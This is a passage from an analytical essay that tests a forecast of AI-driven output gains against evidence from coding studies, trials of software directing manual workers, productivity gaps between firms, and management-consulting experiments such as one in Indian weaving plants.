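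Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, checked whether the extra code became finished software. They used records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent. But the number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and they could rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. Colleagues still had to review the code, and they took longer, wrote more comments and asked for changes more often.

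Kwa, a researcher at METR, used economic models to estimate how much AI researchers' output rises when they produce more code (Kwa 2026). Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If research required code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double a researcher's output and the amount of code they produced, because the other half of the job would take as long as before. Since the amount of code rose eightfold, researchers must be finding uses for the extra code.

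Kwa's simplest model therefore lets extra code partly make up for a lack of other work:

output = (code)^½ × (other work)^½

Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Kwa lowers this estimate to about 2.5 because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If AI also writes almost twice as many lines for the same function, as METR's early trial gave some evidence it does, the figure falls to about two. It could be lower still if researchers are writing a lot of code they don't need. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

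A faster researcher doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic in late 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

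### Multipliers for whole jobs

Surveys cover whole jobs more easily than trials do, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, as METR's first trial showed. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate for the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the question's wording. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more. It could see the finished work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

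The table converts the results into multipliers, where 1 means no change. For studies that measured time, the multiplier is the old time divided by the new.

| Source | What it measures | AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole jobs** | | | |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Problems solved per hour by support agents | GPT-3, 2020–21 | 1.15 |
| Ni and colleagues | Speed of customer-service chats | Qwen, early 2024 | 1.01 |
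| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Pull requests per engineer | Coding agents, early 2026 | 1.24 |
| Chen and Stratton | Finished software per firm | Coding agents, up to March 2026 | At most 1.12 |
| METR | Technical workers' reports of value | Various, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 |
| Kwa | Modelled output of researchers at Anthropic | Anthropic's models, spring 2026 | About 2.5 |
| **Single tasks** | | | |
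| METR | Developers' speed, first trial | Early 2025 | 0.84 |
| METR | Developers' speed, second trial | Late 2025 | 1.04 to 1.22, probably too low |

Forethought's factor of two for workers is near the top of this range. The multipliers that approach or exceed it come from technical and research work, where AI can write much of the product. The support agents are a closer comparison for a bricklayer directed by AI, because they received AI advice but still had to carry out each chat themselves. Their 15 per cent gain came from a model that is now about six years old, and they ignored most of its suggestions. A current model would probably give better advice on more problems, but a bricklayer who followed all of it would still have to lay every brick.

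## What happens when software directs manual workers?

Software that directs manual workers has usually raised output by 3 to 20 per cent in jobs the workers already knew. Gains can be much larger when people attempt a difficult task for the first time, and in one trial smart glasses nearly doubled their speed. These trials are the closest existing test of AI-directed labour, but most of the tools did only one part of a supervisor's job: assigning tasks, giving instructions, monitoring the work or redesigning it.

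### Deciding who does what, and where

In December 2019, taxi drivers in Yokohama, Japan, tried an app that forecasts demand and suggests routes for finding passengers. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, analysed 62,309 searches by 520 drivers. Drivers tended to turn the app on when business was slow, so searches with the app took longer on average than those without it. To allow for this, the researchers compared each driver's searches with and without the app, and adjusted for the district, date and hour. The app shortened searches by 5 per cent overall, by 7 per cent for less skilled drivers and hardly at all for highly skilled ones.

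The drivers spent about 58 per cent of their working time searching, so cutting search time by 5 per cent would let them make only about 3 per cent more trips. If the app had eliminated searching, they could have made about 2.4 times as many. Carl Shulman's argument that factory workers spend most of their time looking and deciding therefore fits taxi drivers fairly well. But the app recovered little of that time, and even a perfect forecast wouldn't eliminate searching, because passengers aren't always nearby. Drivers with the app may also have gained partly by picking up passengers whom other drivers would have found. Only about 6 per cent of the city's drivers had the app, and if every driver followed it, they might compete for passengers in the same streets.

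An experiment in an Alibaba warehouse produced a larger gain without improving the decisions themselves. Workers there collect the products on a "pick list". For 15 days, a machine that appeared to use an algorithm gave half of them their lists, and a person gave the other half theirs. The same rule determined the lists in both groups. Even so, *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* reports that workers picked 16 to 18 per cent more efficiently when the lists seemed to come from an algorithm. They also thought the process was much fairer, perhaps because a machine doesn't have favourites.

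The experiment involved only 50 workers, according to Washington University's Olin Blog (2021), but a second one with different workers gave similar results. The workers evidently could have worked faster all along, so the gain came from effort rather than know-how. The gain might not last if they came to distrust the algorithm.

Algorithms can also assign work badly. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes an office experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. When an algorithm replaced managers in assigning cases, the share finished on time fell by five percentage points.

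### Telling workers what to do next

Live directions to each product made shoppers only slightly faster at Instacart, an American company whose workers collect and deliver groceries. A randomised trial gave the directions to some of nearly 6,000 shoppers in about 160 shops, according to INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026). Shoppers with directions picked products 3.3 per cent faster, and refunds fell by 3.8 per cent. INFORMS, which publishes the journal that carried the study, also reports a 3.2 per cent rise in "productivity". The study itself, *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work*, describes this as a rise in the volume of work, which could partly mean that people accepted more orders.

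The directions also made shoppers about a third more likely to work in more than one shop, presumably because they no longer had to know each shop's layout. Less skilled shoppers caught up somewhat with more skilled ones, but they needed experience to benefit fully. Newcomers relied on the directions more but did not consistently do better.

Instructions help much more when the task is new and difficult. *Seeing the Bigger Picture?* (Wuttke, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) tested augmented-reality glasses that recognise components and show the wearer the next step in an electronics plant. Half of the 50 participants learned two new tasks with the glasses and half from paper. On the difficult task, those with glasses took 44 per cent less time, making them nearly 1.8 times as fast. On the simple task they saved only about 15 per cent, according to *Employees with AR glasses work faster but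 do not fully internalize tasks*, a press release from the Technical University of Munich (TUM).

When both groups later repeated the difficult task without instructions, the people who had learned it with glasses took 23 per cent longer than those who had learned from paper. David Wuttke compares them to drivers who can't find their way around a city without satellite navigation. This matters less if workers always wear the glasses, but a factory that depended on the glasses would struggle during a system failure.

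Part of the benefit of glasses may come simply from replacing bad paper instructions. Gürerk, Bohné and Alvarez Alonso (2025), in *Productivity and learning effects of augmented reality head-mounted displays*, tested this by giving 23 apprentices the same instructions for repairing a damaged windscreen, eleven on a headset and twelve on a smartphone. The headset group did better work on the first repair but took about as long as the smartphone group. When both groups repeated the repair four weeks later, the headset group averaged 34.9 minutes and the smartphone group 40.1, and the difference in quality had largely disappeared.

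Practice can matter more than the type of instruction. Johannes Funk and Ludger Schmidt (2021), in *Evaluation of an Augmented Reality Instruction for a Complex Assembly Task*, asked 16 trainees to assemble five emergency door handles for trains. Half followed paper instructions, and half pointed a phone at the workbench to see three-dimensional models of the parts. The phone group was slower on the first handle, at 10.1 minutes against 8.5, but faster on the fifth, at 2.9 minutes against 3.5. The paper group became about two and a half times as fast over the five attempts, while the phone group finished only about 20 per cent faster than the paper group.

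### Monitoring and correcting

Monitoring can lower output as well as raise it. In 2012, managers at an Indian clothing factory installed devices overnight that used radio tags to count each worker's output in real time. *A Numbers Game* (Ranganathan and Benson, 2020) found that the count raised productivity in simple work and reduced it in complex work. The simple work was making trousers and the complex work was making jackets, according to Stanford GSB's *The Good and Bad of Measuring Worker Output in Real Time*.

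Ranganathan and Benson argue that workers turned the count into a private game, which motivated them if the count reflected their work and discouraged them if it didn't. For example, a jacket maker who sews a difficult sleeve carefully might get only a low score. Counting faster would not solve this problem, but an AI that could judge the work on the sleeve might.

The devices in the clothing factory showed workers a number without telling them how to improve it. Markus Funk, Sven Mayer and Albrecht Schmidt (2015) built a system closer to live direction. It followed the work with a depth camera, which measures how far away objects are, and projected the appropriate instruction onto the workplace. They tested it at a sheltered workshop with 15 cognitively impaired workers who normally followed picture instructions. With the projections, the workers assembled more complex products up to three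 times as fast and made up to 50 per cent fewer errors.

This is the only gain here that exceeds Forethought's factor of two, but it is a best case for people who had unusual difficulty with the ordinary instructions. Skilled workers may not need such help. In an eleven-day trial described by Johannes Funk and Schmidt, a system at a workstation for motor starters pointed out the right parts and flagged mistakes. It made unskilled workers faster and experts slower.

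Experienced workers may still want help with unfamiliar problems, which are common on building sites. Prilla, Gutzmann and Dossena studied head-mounted displays for remote support in the German craft sector, where firms often have to run several sites at once with too few experts. An AI as good as those experts could help workers on every site at the same time. *New workers or new tasks*, a May 2026 paper on 34 naval maintenance workers, found that augmented-reality guidance shortened tasks most for inexperienced people and when workers switched between types of task. Repair jobs that change every hour might therefore benefit more than an assembly line that makes the same part all day.

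### Changing the work itself

Software can also use records of what workers do to change the process. In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm specifies which items packers should put in which box, and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages. Sometimes they had information the algorithm lacked and a better solution. Other times they couldn't follow a complicated packing plan exactly, or didn't want to, and took a larger box.

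Sun and colleagues used machine learning to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, this cut the share of targeted packages moved to a larger box from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and reduced their packing time by 4.5 per cent.

Changes to a whole plant could achieve more, but the evidence is weaker. A Western Digital storage-device factory in Thailand raised the productivity of its frontline workers by 21 per cent, according to *Boosting frontline productivity with Microsoft's digital and AI solutions* in the trade magazine Technology Record. The factory connected its machines to a network, used AI to predict when they would need maintenance, automated process control, and redefined nearly half of its job roles. The magazine took the figure from a white paper by the World Economic Forum and McKinsey,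 and mentions no comparison with similar factories. Much of the gain may belong to Forethought's factor for better-run organisations, since the factory changed its equipment and jobs as well as how people worked.

Directing workers could make it harder to learn from them. When Wuttke and colleagues asked participants how to improve the production process, the people who had used glasses gave less useful suggestions than those who had used paper. Unless an AI could make up for this by finding better improvements itself, a factory might gain speed now but lose some of the ideas that would have made it faster later.

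### When people can't or won't follow

Workers often ignore software that could help them. In Yokohama, 61 per cent of the taxi drivers never turned the app on. The University of Tokyo's *AI narrows the productivity gap* (2025) notes that many of them were less skilled drivers who could have gained from it. Making the advice compulsory would also stop workers from overriding it for good reason, as when a packer can see that a box is damaged. An AI that watched the work might be able to tell good overrides from bad ones.

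Even a worker who follows every instruction may not raise output. If a conveyor delivers one car a minute, a fitter who learns to finish in 40 seconds instead of 55 just waits longer for the next car. The factory gains only if it speeds up the whole line or gives the fitter more to do, and either change takes away the fitter's pauses.

Losing those pauses can be dangerous. Staff of a US Senate committee reported in December 2024 that Amazon's internal studies had linked the pace of its warehouse work to injuries. Amazon disputed the report. Most of the instruction trials, such as the one in which apprentices repaired two windscreens four weeks apart, were too short to reveal such harm. AI direction could reduce injuries if it corrected how people lift, or increase them if it filled every spare second. Injuries and resignations would lower the gain in output, because the firm would have to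 replace experienced workers with new ones.

People may also object to being managed by software even if it makes them more productive. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) notes that managers usually judge warehouse workers against fixed productivity targets, but it also describes a "lenient" form of algorithmic management that does not target individual performance. App-based workers can face harsher treatment. In a 2025 Human Rights Watch survey cited in Tech Policy Press' *The Case for Regulating App-Based Work*, over a third of gig workers had lost access to a platform at least once, and nearly half of those cases turned out to be mistakes.

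Several laws already limit how far employers can automate supervision. The European Union's data-protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person, such as dismissal. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, so employers may still use cameras to detect tired workers. The Act also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, a human must decide whether to suspend or dismiss someone who works through an app. Since 2022, California has barred warehouses from enforcing quotas that leave workers no time for breaks or the toilet.

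These laws restrict surveillance, discipline and pace, but none of them stops an AI from telling a worker which bolt to tighten. They would therefore slow the use of AI to enforce work rules more than its use to give advice. That could matter a lot for output, because the largest gain among experienced warehouse workers came from extra effort.

### How close is this to a doubling?

The table converts the results into multipliers, as for office work. The taxi figure is the estimated effect on trips, and the others compare speed or efficiency.

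| Source | Work and tool | Compared with | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanazawa and colleagues | Taxi driving with demand forecasts | No forecasts | 1.03 |
| *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work* | Collecting groceries with live directions | No directions | 1.03 |
| Sun and colleagues | Packing targeted packages with adjusted instructions | Original instructions | 1.05 |
| *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* | Picking from lists apparently assigned by an algorithm | Lists from a person | 1.16 to 1.18 |
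| Gürerk and colleagues | Second windscreen repair with a headset | Smartphone | 1.15 |
| Johannes Funk and Schmidt | Fifth door handle with a phone display | Paper | 1.21 |
| Wuttke and colleagues | New, difficult assembly task with smart glasses | Paper | 1.78 |
| Markus Funk and colleagues | Complex assembly by cognitively impaired workers, with projections | Pictures | Up to 3 |

The gain across a whole job depends on how much of the work is unfamiliar to the worker. Suppose a mechanic spends a tenth of the week on difficult, unfamiliar tasks. If AI made the mechanic 1.78 times as fast at those and 1.05 times as fast at everything else, weekly output would rise by about 10 per cent. If unfamiliar tasks took up half the week, it would rise by about 32 per cent.

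The gains on new tasks are more relevant to another part of the tenfold estimate, the doubling of the manual workforce. An accountant who becomes a bricklayer faces months of unfamiliar tasks, and good instructions could make them useful sooner. But this would mainly bring newcomers closer to the output of ordinary bricklayers, and would not make ordinary bricklayers twice as productive.

Forethought imagines an AI that would follow each worker continuously and adjust its advice to what it saw. Most of the tools in the trials were much less capable. The windscreen app showed the next step when the apprentice tapped a button, whether or not the last step had gone well. In the door-handle trial, a human experimenter held up a card when a trainee made a mistake. Many assembly aids still show a fixed sequence of steps and can't detect what state the product is in.

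An AI like that could probably exceed most of the multipliers in the table, because it could catch mistakes and hesitation that these tools missed. It could do less to shorten the time an assembler spends pressing in pins and turning screws. Whether it could double output in a given job depends largely on how much of the working day is lost to mistakes and hesitation, and how much is spent on physical work.

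## How far apart are well-run and badly run firms?

In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets almost twice as much output as a plant at the 10th from the same labour, equipment and materials. Forethought's factor of three for better-run organisations assumes that AI could bring the average firm close to the top of a range like this. But management practices, as measured by surveys, account for only about a fifth of the gap. Raising the average firm's practices to the level of the best firms might increase its output by 10 to 50 per cent. The rest of the gap comes from better products, newer equipment, research, skilled staff, luck and errors in the data, some of which AI could change more easily than others.

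### Twice the output from the same inputs

Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reviewed research on why some businesses produce more than others. In the average American manufacturing industry, a business at the 90th percentile of total factor productivity (TFP) produced 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th percentile. The industries are narrowly defined, and Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, gives saw-blade manufacturing as an example. In an industry with a gap one standard deviation wider than average, the ratio is about 2.3.

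These gaps last for years. A plant that is 20 per cent more productive than average this year will typically be 12 to 16 per cent above average next year. Less productive plants are more likely to close, but enough survive for the gap to persist.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024), produced with the Census Bureau, measures these gaps in 86 US manufacturing industries up to 2021. It mainly compares plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles, which leaves out the extremes. In the average industry in 2021, the better plant had about 1.7 times the TFP of the worse one and produced 2.6 times as much per hour of work. Both gaps have widened since 1987, when the ratios were about 1.6 and 2.3.

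Output per hour varies more than TFP because it also reflects differences in equipment. *Dispersion in Dispersion* (Cunningham, Foster and colleagues, 2022) reports that output per hour at the 90th percentile is about 5.9 times that at the 10th.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Retail Sector Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP) Released* (2025) extended the two agencies' figures to shops. The figures don't cover construction, where AI might direct a large share of manual workers.

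### How Forethought gets a factor of three

Forethought estimates how much more productive a firm is if it is two SDs above the average. On a bell curve, that is the best firm in about 44. Syverson's ratio of 1.92 leads to a multiplier in three steps:

1. On a logarithmic scale, a ratio of 1.92 is a gap of 0.65.
2. The 90th and 10th percentiles of a bell curve are 2.56 SDs apart, so one SD is 0.65 ÷ 2.56, or about 0.25.
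3. Two SDs are therefore about 0.51, and e^0.51 is 1.66.

Forethought's other two sources are *Productivity Dispersion, Entry, and Growth in U.S. Manufacturing Industries* (Cunningham, Foster and colleagues, 2021) and *Rekindling US productivity for a new era* (Atkins, White and colleagues, 2023), a report from the consultancy McKinsey. In the McKinsey report, leading American manufacturers were 5.4 times as productive as laggards. (A footnote defines the two groups by how fast their productivity grew, but this is probably a mistake, since the official figure for productivity levels is similar.) The table applies the same calculation to each source and adds the newest official figure.

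| Source | What it compares | Ratio | SD in logarithms | Two SDs above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syverson | TFP, 90th and 10th percentiles | 1.92 | 0.25 | 1.7x |
| Cunningham and colleagues | TFP, 75th and 25th percentiles | 1.7 | 0.39 | 2.2x |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | TFP in 2021, larger plants count for more | 1.6 | 0.36 | 2.1x |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Output per hour, 75th and 25th percentiles | 2.4 | 0.65 | 3.7x |
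| Atkins and colleagues | Output per hour, 90th and 10th percentiles | 5.4 | 0.66 | 3.7x |

This reproduces Forethought's range of 1.7 to 3.7, from which Forethought chose 3. The result depends on the target as much as it did for workers. If AI brought the average firm only up to the 90th percentile, output would rise by a factor of 1.4 with the narrowest spread and 2.3 with the widest.

The figures greater than three all measure output per hour, so they partly reflect differences in equipment. Forethought used two SDs for firms, instead of the three it used for workers, because AI without advanced robots could do little to improve equipment quickly. But a firm two SDs above average in output per hour probably still has better machines than the average firm, and an AI manager can't supply those. TFP adjusts for the value of each plant's machines, and on that measure a difference of two SDs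 is a factor of only 1.7 to 2.2.

However, TFP understates the gain in one respect, because the official statistics count materials as an input. A better-run trailer factory may waste less steel, but it still needs roughly the same amount in each trailer. Most of its advantage must then come from its workers and machines. Suppose materials make up half of costs and no plant can save any. Then:

output from the same workers and machines = TFP^(1 ÷ (1 − 0.5)) = TFP²

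A plant with 1.66 times the TFP would make about 2.8 times as many trailers with the same staff and equipment, and would buy 2.8 times as much steel. So a factor of three is possible even on Syverson's narrow spread, if AI can close the whole gap and suppliers can deliver the steel.

### Why the measured gap can mislead

Most of these statistics measure output by its sales value, because few plants report quantities. If one bakery charges more than another because it is the only one in its village, it will look more productive even though it bakes no more bread, and AI couldn't give every bakery that advantage.

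Sales figures can also understate the gap in efficiency between firms, because efficient firms may charge less. If an efficient bakery sells its bread more cheaply than its rival, its lead in sales will be smaller than its lead in loaves produced. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) found that physical efficiency varies more than sales-based figures imply. This supports Forethought's case, since its estimate concerns physical output.

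Errors in the data, by contrast, make firms look further apart than they are. *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which about half of the variation in firms' measured TFP appears to be error. If so, the true SD on the narrow spread is about 0.18 instead of 0.25, and a firm two SDs above average is 1.4 times as productive as the average firm, not 1.7 times.

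Plants in the same official industry can also make very different things. Beverage manufacturing has some of the widest gaps in TFP. In 2000, a plant at the 75th percentile was 3.3 times as productive as one at the 25th. But the category includes ice, bottled water, beer, wine and spirits, and good management can't make an ice plant earn as much as a distillery. Among makers of vehicle bodies and trailers, whose products have more in common, the ratio was only 1.3 in 2021. The McKinsey report found that the leading semiconductor manufacturers produced 38 times as much per hour as the least productive ones, a gap that is hard to explain by good management alone.

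Some gaps exist because firms are trying things that nobody yet knows will work. Cunningham and colleagues (2021) found that in high-tech industries, a wave of new plants tends to widen the gaps in TFP over the next two years. The gaps then narrow, and productivity grows faster. One explanation is that new firms try different designs, and those that choose badly close or change course. AI could help other firms copy a successful design sooner, but only after someone has found it.

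A simple average across firms also tends to overstate the possible gain, because productive firms tend to be larger and so already account for more of the economy than their number suggests. Suppose half the firms in an industry produce one unit per worker per hour and half produce two, but the better firms employ three-quarters of the workers. Raising every firm to two units would increase the industry's output by 14 per cent, because the average worker already produces 1.75. The simple average across firms is only 1.5, which would imply a gain of a third.

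On the widest spread, a firm two SDs up produces 3.7 times as much per hour as the median firm, but only 3.0 times as much as the mean, because very productive firms pull the mean up. Real industries also have more of these firms than a bell curve would. In the official data, the TFP gap between the 99th and 90th percentiles is wider than the gap between the 75th and 25th. The very best plants are therefore further ahead than Forethought's method assumes, though unusual products and data errors are also most likely to appear at the extremes.

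### Scoring management

To find out how much of the gap comes from management, researchers first needed a way to measure it. In 2007, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen introduced the World Management Survey, which used telephone interviews with managers. They and others then worked with the Census Bureau on a written version for American factories. The law required plants to answer, and about 35,000 responded in each of two rounds, for 2010 and 2015.

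The American survey has 16 questions about monitoring, targets and incentives. One is how often the plant tracks its performance indicators, with answers from "never" to "hourly or more frequently". Another is whether the plant promotes managers for performance and ability or for other reasons, such as family connections. Each answer scores between 0 and 1, and the plant's overall score is the average.

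The average plant scored 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Eighteen per cent of plants scored at least 0.75, and 27 per cent scored less than 0.5. About 40 per cent of the variation in scores was between plants of the same firm, so many firms apparently have good practices in one factory that they have not copied to another.

Plants with higher management scores tend to do better. A plant one standard deviation above the average was 3.1 percentage points less likely to close within five years, when the usual rate was 11.8 per cent, and it added jobs faster. Better-managed plants are also larger. Those with scores around the 25th percentile had about 50 employees, and those around the 75th had about 120, so the typical worker already has better managers than the typical plant does.

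### A fifth of the gap

Bloom and colleagues write that management practices account for more than 20 per cent of the variation in productivity. Readers could easily take this to mean a share of the variance (the square of the SD). If management explained a fifth of the variance, the SD of its contribution would be √0.2, or 45 per cent, of the SD of productivity. Improving management by two SDs would then multiply output by 1.26 with the narrowest spread of productivity and by 1.8 with the widest.

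But the 20 per cent is a share of the gap, so the gain is much smaller. Bloom and colleagues compared a firm at the 90th percentile for management with one at the 10th. The productivity difference associated with those scores was 22 per cent of the logarithmic gap between the most and least productive firms when measured by value added per worker, and 18 per cent when measured by TFP. Management explains only about 4 per cent of the variance in productivity.

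If the 22 per cent applies to a 90–10 ratio of 5.4, the better-managed firm produces 5.4^0.22, or about 1.4 times as much per worker as the badly managed one. Raising the average firm by two SDs multiplies output per worker by about 1.3. On Syverson's narrow TFP spread, the same improvement multiplies TFP by about 1.1. If materials again make up half of costs and firms can't save any, the same workers and machines produce about 1.2 times as much.

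These estimated gains may be too low because the scores are unreliable. An administrative mistake in the first round led about 500 plants to fill in the survey twice, with a different person answering each time. Comparing the two sets of answers showed that about half of the variation in scores was error.

When Bloom and colleagues used one person's answers to correct for errors in the other's, the productivity difference associated with a given difference in score roughly doubled. But true scores vary less than recorded ones, so the gain from two SDs of better management rises by less, a factor of about 1.4 on a logarithmic scale. This raises the multipliers to 1.14 on the narrow spread and 1.5 on the wide one.

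These estimates may also be too high, because good management may not be what makes these firms productive. A profitable firm can afford to hire people to track its performance, and a talented owner may improve both the survey answers and the products. After allowing for equipment, materials, education and industry, a plant that scored 0.1 higher than another was about 2.1 per cent more productive. When the same plant raised its own score by 0.1 between 2010 and 2015, its productivity rose by only 0.8 per cent. Errors in the scores distort measured changes over time more than differences between plants, so 0.8 per cent is probably too low. Bloom and colleagues do not claim that this analysis proves cause and effect, but they point to experiments in India and Mexico in which better management raised productivity.

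### What else could AI improve?

The survey records whether a plant has a routine, but not how good the resulting decisions are. Two factories may both earn full marks for checking their figures every hour, even if a manager at one uses them to spot a slowing machine and replace a bearing before it fails, while at the other nobody acts on them. AI might help the second factory most, but its score wouldn't rise because it already has full marks.

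The scale also has a maximum of 1, and a factory two SDs above the average already scores 0.96. A factory run by an AI that planned every delivery and repair better than any human manager could therefore not score much higher than the best factories do today. So the gains of 1.1 to 1.5 are estimates only of what AI could achieve by spreading existing routines.

Bloom and colleagues also measured three other influences on productivity. Research spending accounted for 22 per cent of the gap in value added per worker, the share of employees with degrees for 16 per cent, and spending on information technology for 12 per cent. These shares overlap, since firms with good managers also tend to do more research and hire more graduates. Together with management, the three accounted for 44 per cent of that gap and 33 per cent of the gap in TFP. AI might partly substitute for research spending, graduates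 and IT spending. For example, a small factory that cannot afford an engineer could ask an AI to redesign a fixture or write software to link its machines.

More than half of the gap remains unexplained. Cunningham and colleagues found in 2022 that a plant's size, its age and the state where it is located account for only a small part of the differences within an industry. The unexplained part presumably includes differences in maintenance, logistics and the choice of products, which AI could improve. It presumably also includes the effects of local monopolies and data errors, which are beyond AI's reach.

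The table shows how the gain depends on which parts of the gap AI can close. The narrow spread is Syverson's for TFP, and the wide one is McKinsey's for output per hour. Each row applies the relevant share to a rise of two standard deviations.

| What AI brings up to the level of the best | Narrow spread | Wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| Management practices | 1.10x | 1.33x |
| Management practices, corrected for errors in the scores | 1.14x | 1.5x |
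| Management, research, technology and skills | 1.18x | 1.8x |
| Half of the whole gap, whatever its causes | 1.29x | 1.9x |
| The whole gap | 1.66x | 3.7x |

To triple output on the wide spread, AI would have to close more than four-fifths of the gap, including much of the part that comes from equipment. On the narrow spread, it would have to close slightly more than the whole gap, even if the factory could buy all the material it needed.

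Product choice may be the most valuable thing for AI to improve, but it is also the hardest to improve in all firms at once. The McKinsey Global Institute found that a small number of firms produced most of the productivity growth it studied, more through bold strategic moves, higher sales and changes in what they sold than through efficiency. Some of those moves, such as dropping a product that wastes good equipment, would help the whole economy if more firms made them, but others work only for the first firm to make them. If every furniture maker asked an AI which chair to sell and got the same answer, the price of that chair would fall.

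### Why good practices haven't already spread

Badly run firms have a strong reason to adopt better routines if these raise output, but some owners may not know about them or may doubt that they would work. Bloom and colleagues compared American counties that had narrowly won or lost a competition to attract a very large plant, usually from a multinational company. Existing plants in the winning counties became better managed, but only in industries that often exchanged managers with the new plant's industry, so good practices seem to spread when people change jobs. AI could spread these practices without anyone having to change jobs.

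A firm may also know about a better management practice but be unable to adopt it. In 2012, Michigan and Indiana introduced "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by stopping them from making fees a condition of employment. Factories there then tied pay, promotion and dismissal more closely to performance, but hardly changed how they monitored production or set targets. If a factory's union opposes performance pay, the factory might be unable to introduce it even if an AI recommends it.

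Firms also need a reason to improve. Baily (2023), in *Lessons from a Career in Productivity Research*, compared the same industries in different countries and concluded that strong competition is good for productivity. A firm with no serious rivals can stay badly run for years, and its owners may ignore advice from an AI just as they would from a consultant.

### Gaps within and between countries

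Hsieh and Klenow (2009) found much wider gaps in China and India than in the United States, with average 90–10 TFP ratios above five. The two-SD calculation then gives a factor of about 3.5, and this time differences in the amount of equipment do not explain it.

But a wide gap in TFP can have causes other than bad management. Hsieh and Klenow examined how much output these countries lose because labour and capital stay in the wrong firms. For example, a state bank may keep lending to a failing factory while a better one nearby can't get a loan to expand. Moving the money and workers to the better factory would raise output even if neither factory improved. Using AI to direct work inside the failing factory would not change where the bank lends.

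Gaps between countries are larger still, so one objection to Forethought's estimate is that it is too low for the world as a whole. If AI can supply the skill and the management, someone could open a factory in India, hire untrained people at local wages and have AI direct them to work to the standard of a good German plant. The owner would make large profits, and others would copy the idea. Output per worker in poor countries might then rise by far more than Forethought's factor of six.

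Davidson accepts that the estimate may be too cautious for poor countries, but also that something other than workers' ability may limit output there. Weak institutions are the obvious candidate. The factory in India might avoid some of their effects by having its own generator and foreign customers. A firm in a country with worse institutions would have more to gain from good management in principle, but would find it harder to turn it into output.

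## How much does output rise when management is deliberately improved?

In the best-known experiment, consultants raised the productivity of Indian textile factories by 17 per cent within a year. About seven years after they left, output per worker was probably a third higher than it would have been without them. In two studies of individual managers, output differed by about 10 to 30 per cent between a poor manager and a very good one. These effects are all far smaller than the tripling that Forethought expects from better-run organisations, though the consultants changed only some of the things an AI could change.

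### Why comparing firms is not enough

Surveys can't show how much a badly managed firm would gain by copying a well-managed one, because success may also bring good management. PEDL (2017), a research programme on private firms in poor countries, points out that following the same firms over time doesn't settle the question either. For example, a firm that wins a big foreign customer might improve its routines and its productivity in the same year.

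Bad management might be a sensible choice. Where wages are very low, a factory might skip quality control because it can mend faulty goods cheaply, and its owner would then gain little from better advice. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues raised this possibility in *Does Management Matter?* (2013) and tested it by giving free consulting to randomly chosen firms, so earlier success couldn't explain why those firms later did better.

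### Thirty-eight practices in Indian weaving plants

The experiment began in 2008 with 17 firms that wove cotton cloth in 28 plants around Mumbai. They had about 270 employees each, which put them among the largest 1 per cent of Indian manufacturers, but they were not well organised. *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials, describes dirty factory floors and yarn stores with no formal system. Oil stains, broken threads and wrong colours were so common that 19 per cent of the workforce did nothing but check and mend cloth. Most plants recorded defects, but none had a standard way to analyse the records and act on them.

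The consultants, from a large international firm, listed 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories. The practices cover operations, quality, stock, staff and orders, and include keeping the floor tidy, sorting defects by type and discussing them every day, servicing looms before they break, and paying bonuses for good performance.

Eleven firms received the full treatment and six formed a control group. The consultants spent about 15 days in each plant in both groups, then gave it a diagnosis and a set of recommendations. Only the treatment plants got help carrying out the recommendations, for about 15 days a month over four months. Many directors were sceptical at first, so the consultants started with the easiest changes in one part of a factory and moved on to harder ones once those had worked.

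The treatment plants used about 25 per cent of the 38 practices before the experiment and 60 per cent by 2011. The control plants, which had received only recommendations, went from 28 to 40 per cent. Average use at more than 100 other plants in the area did not change.

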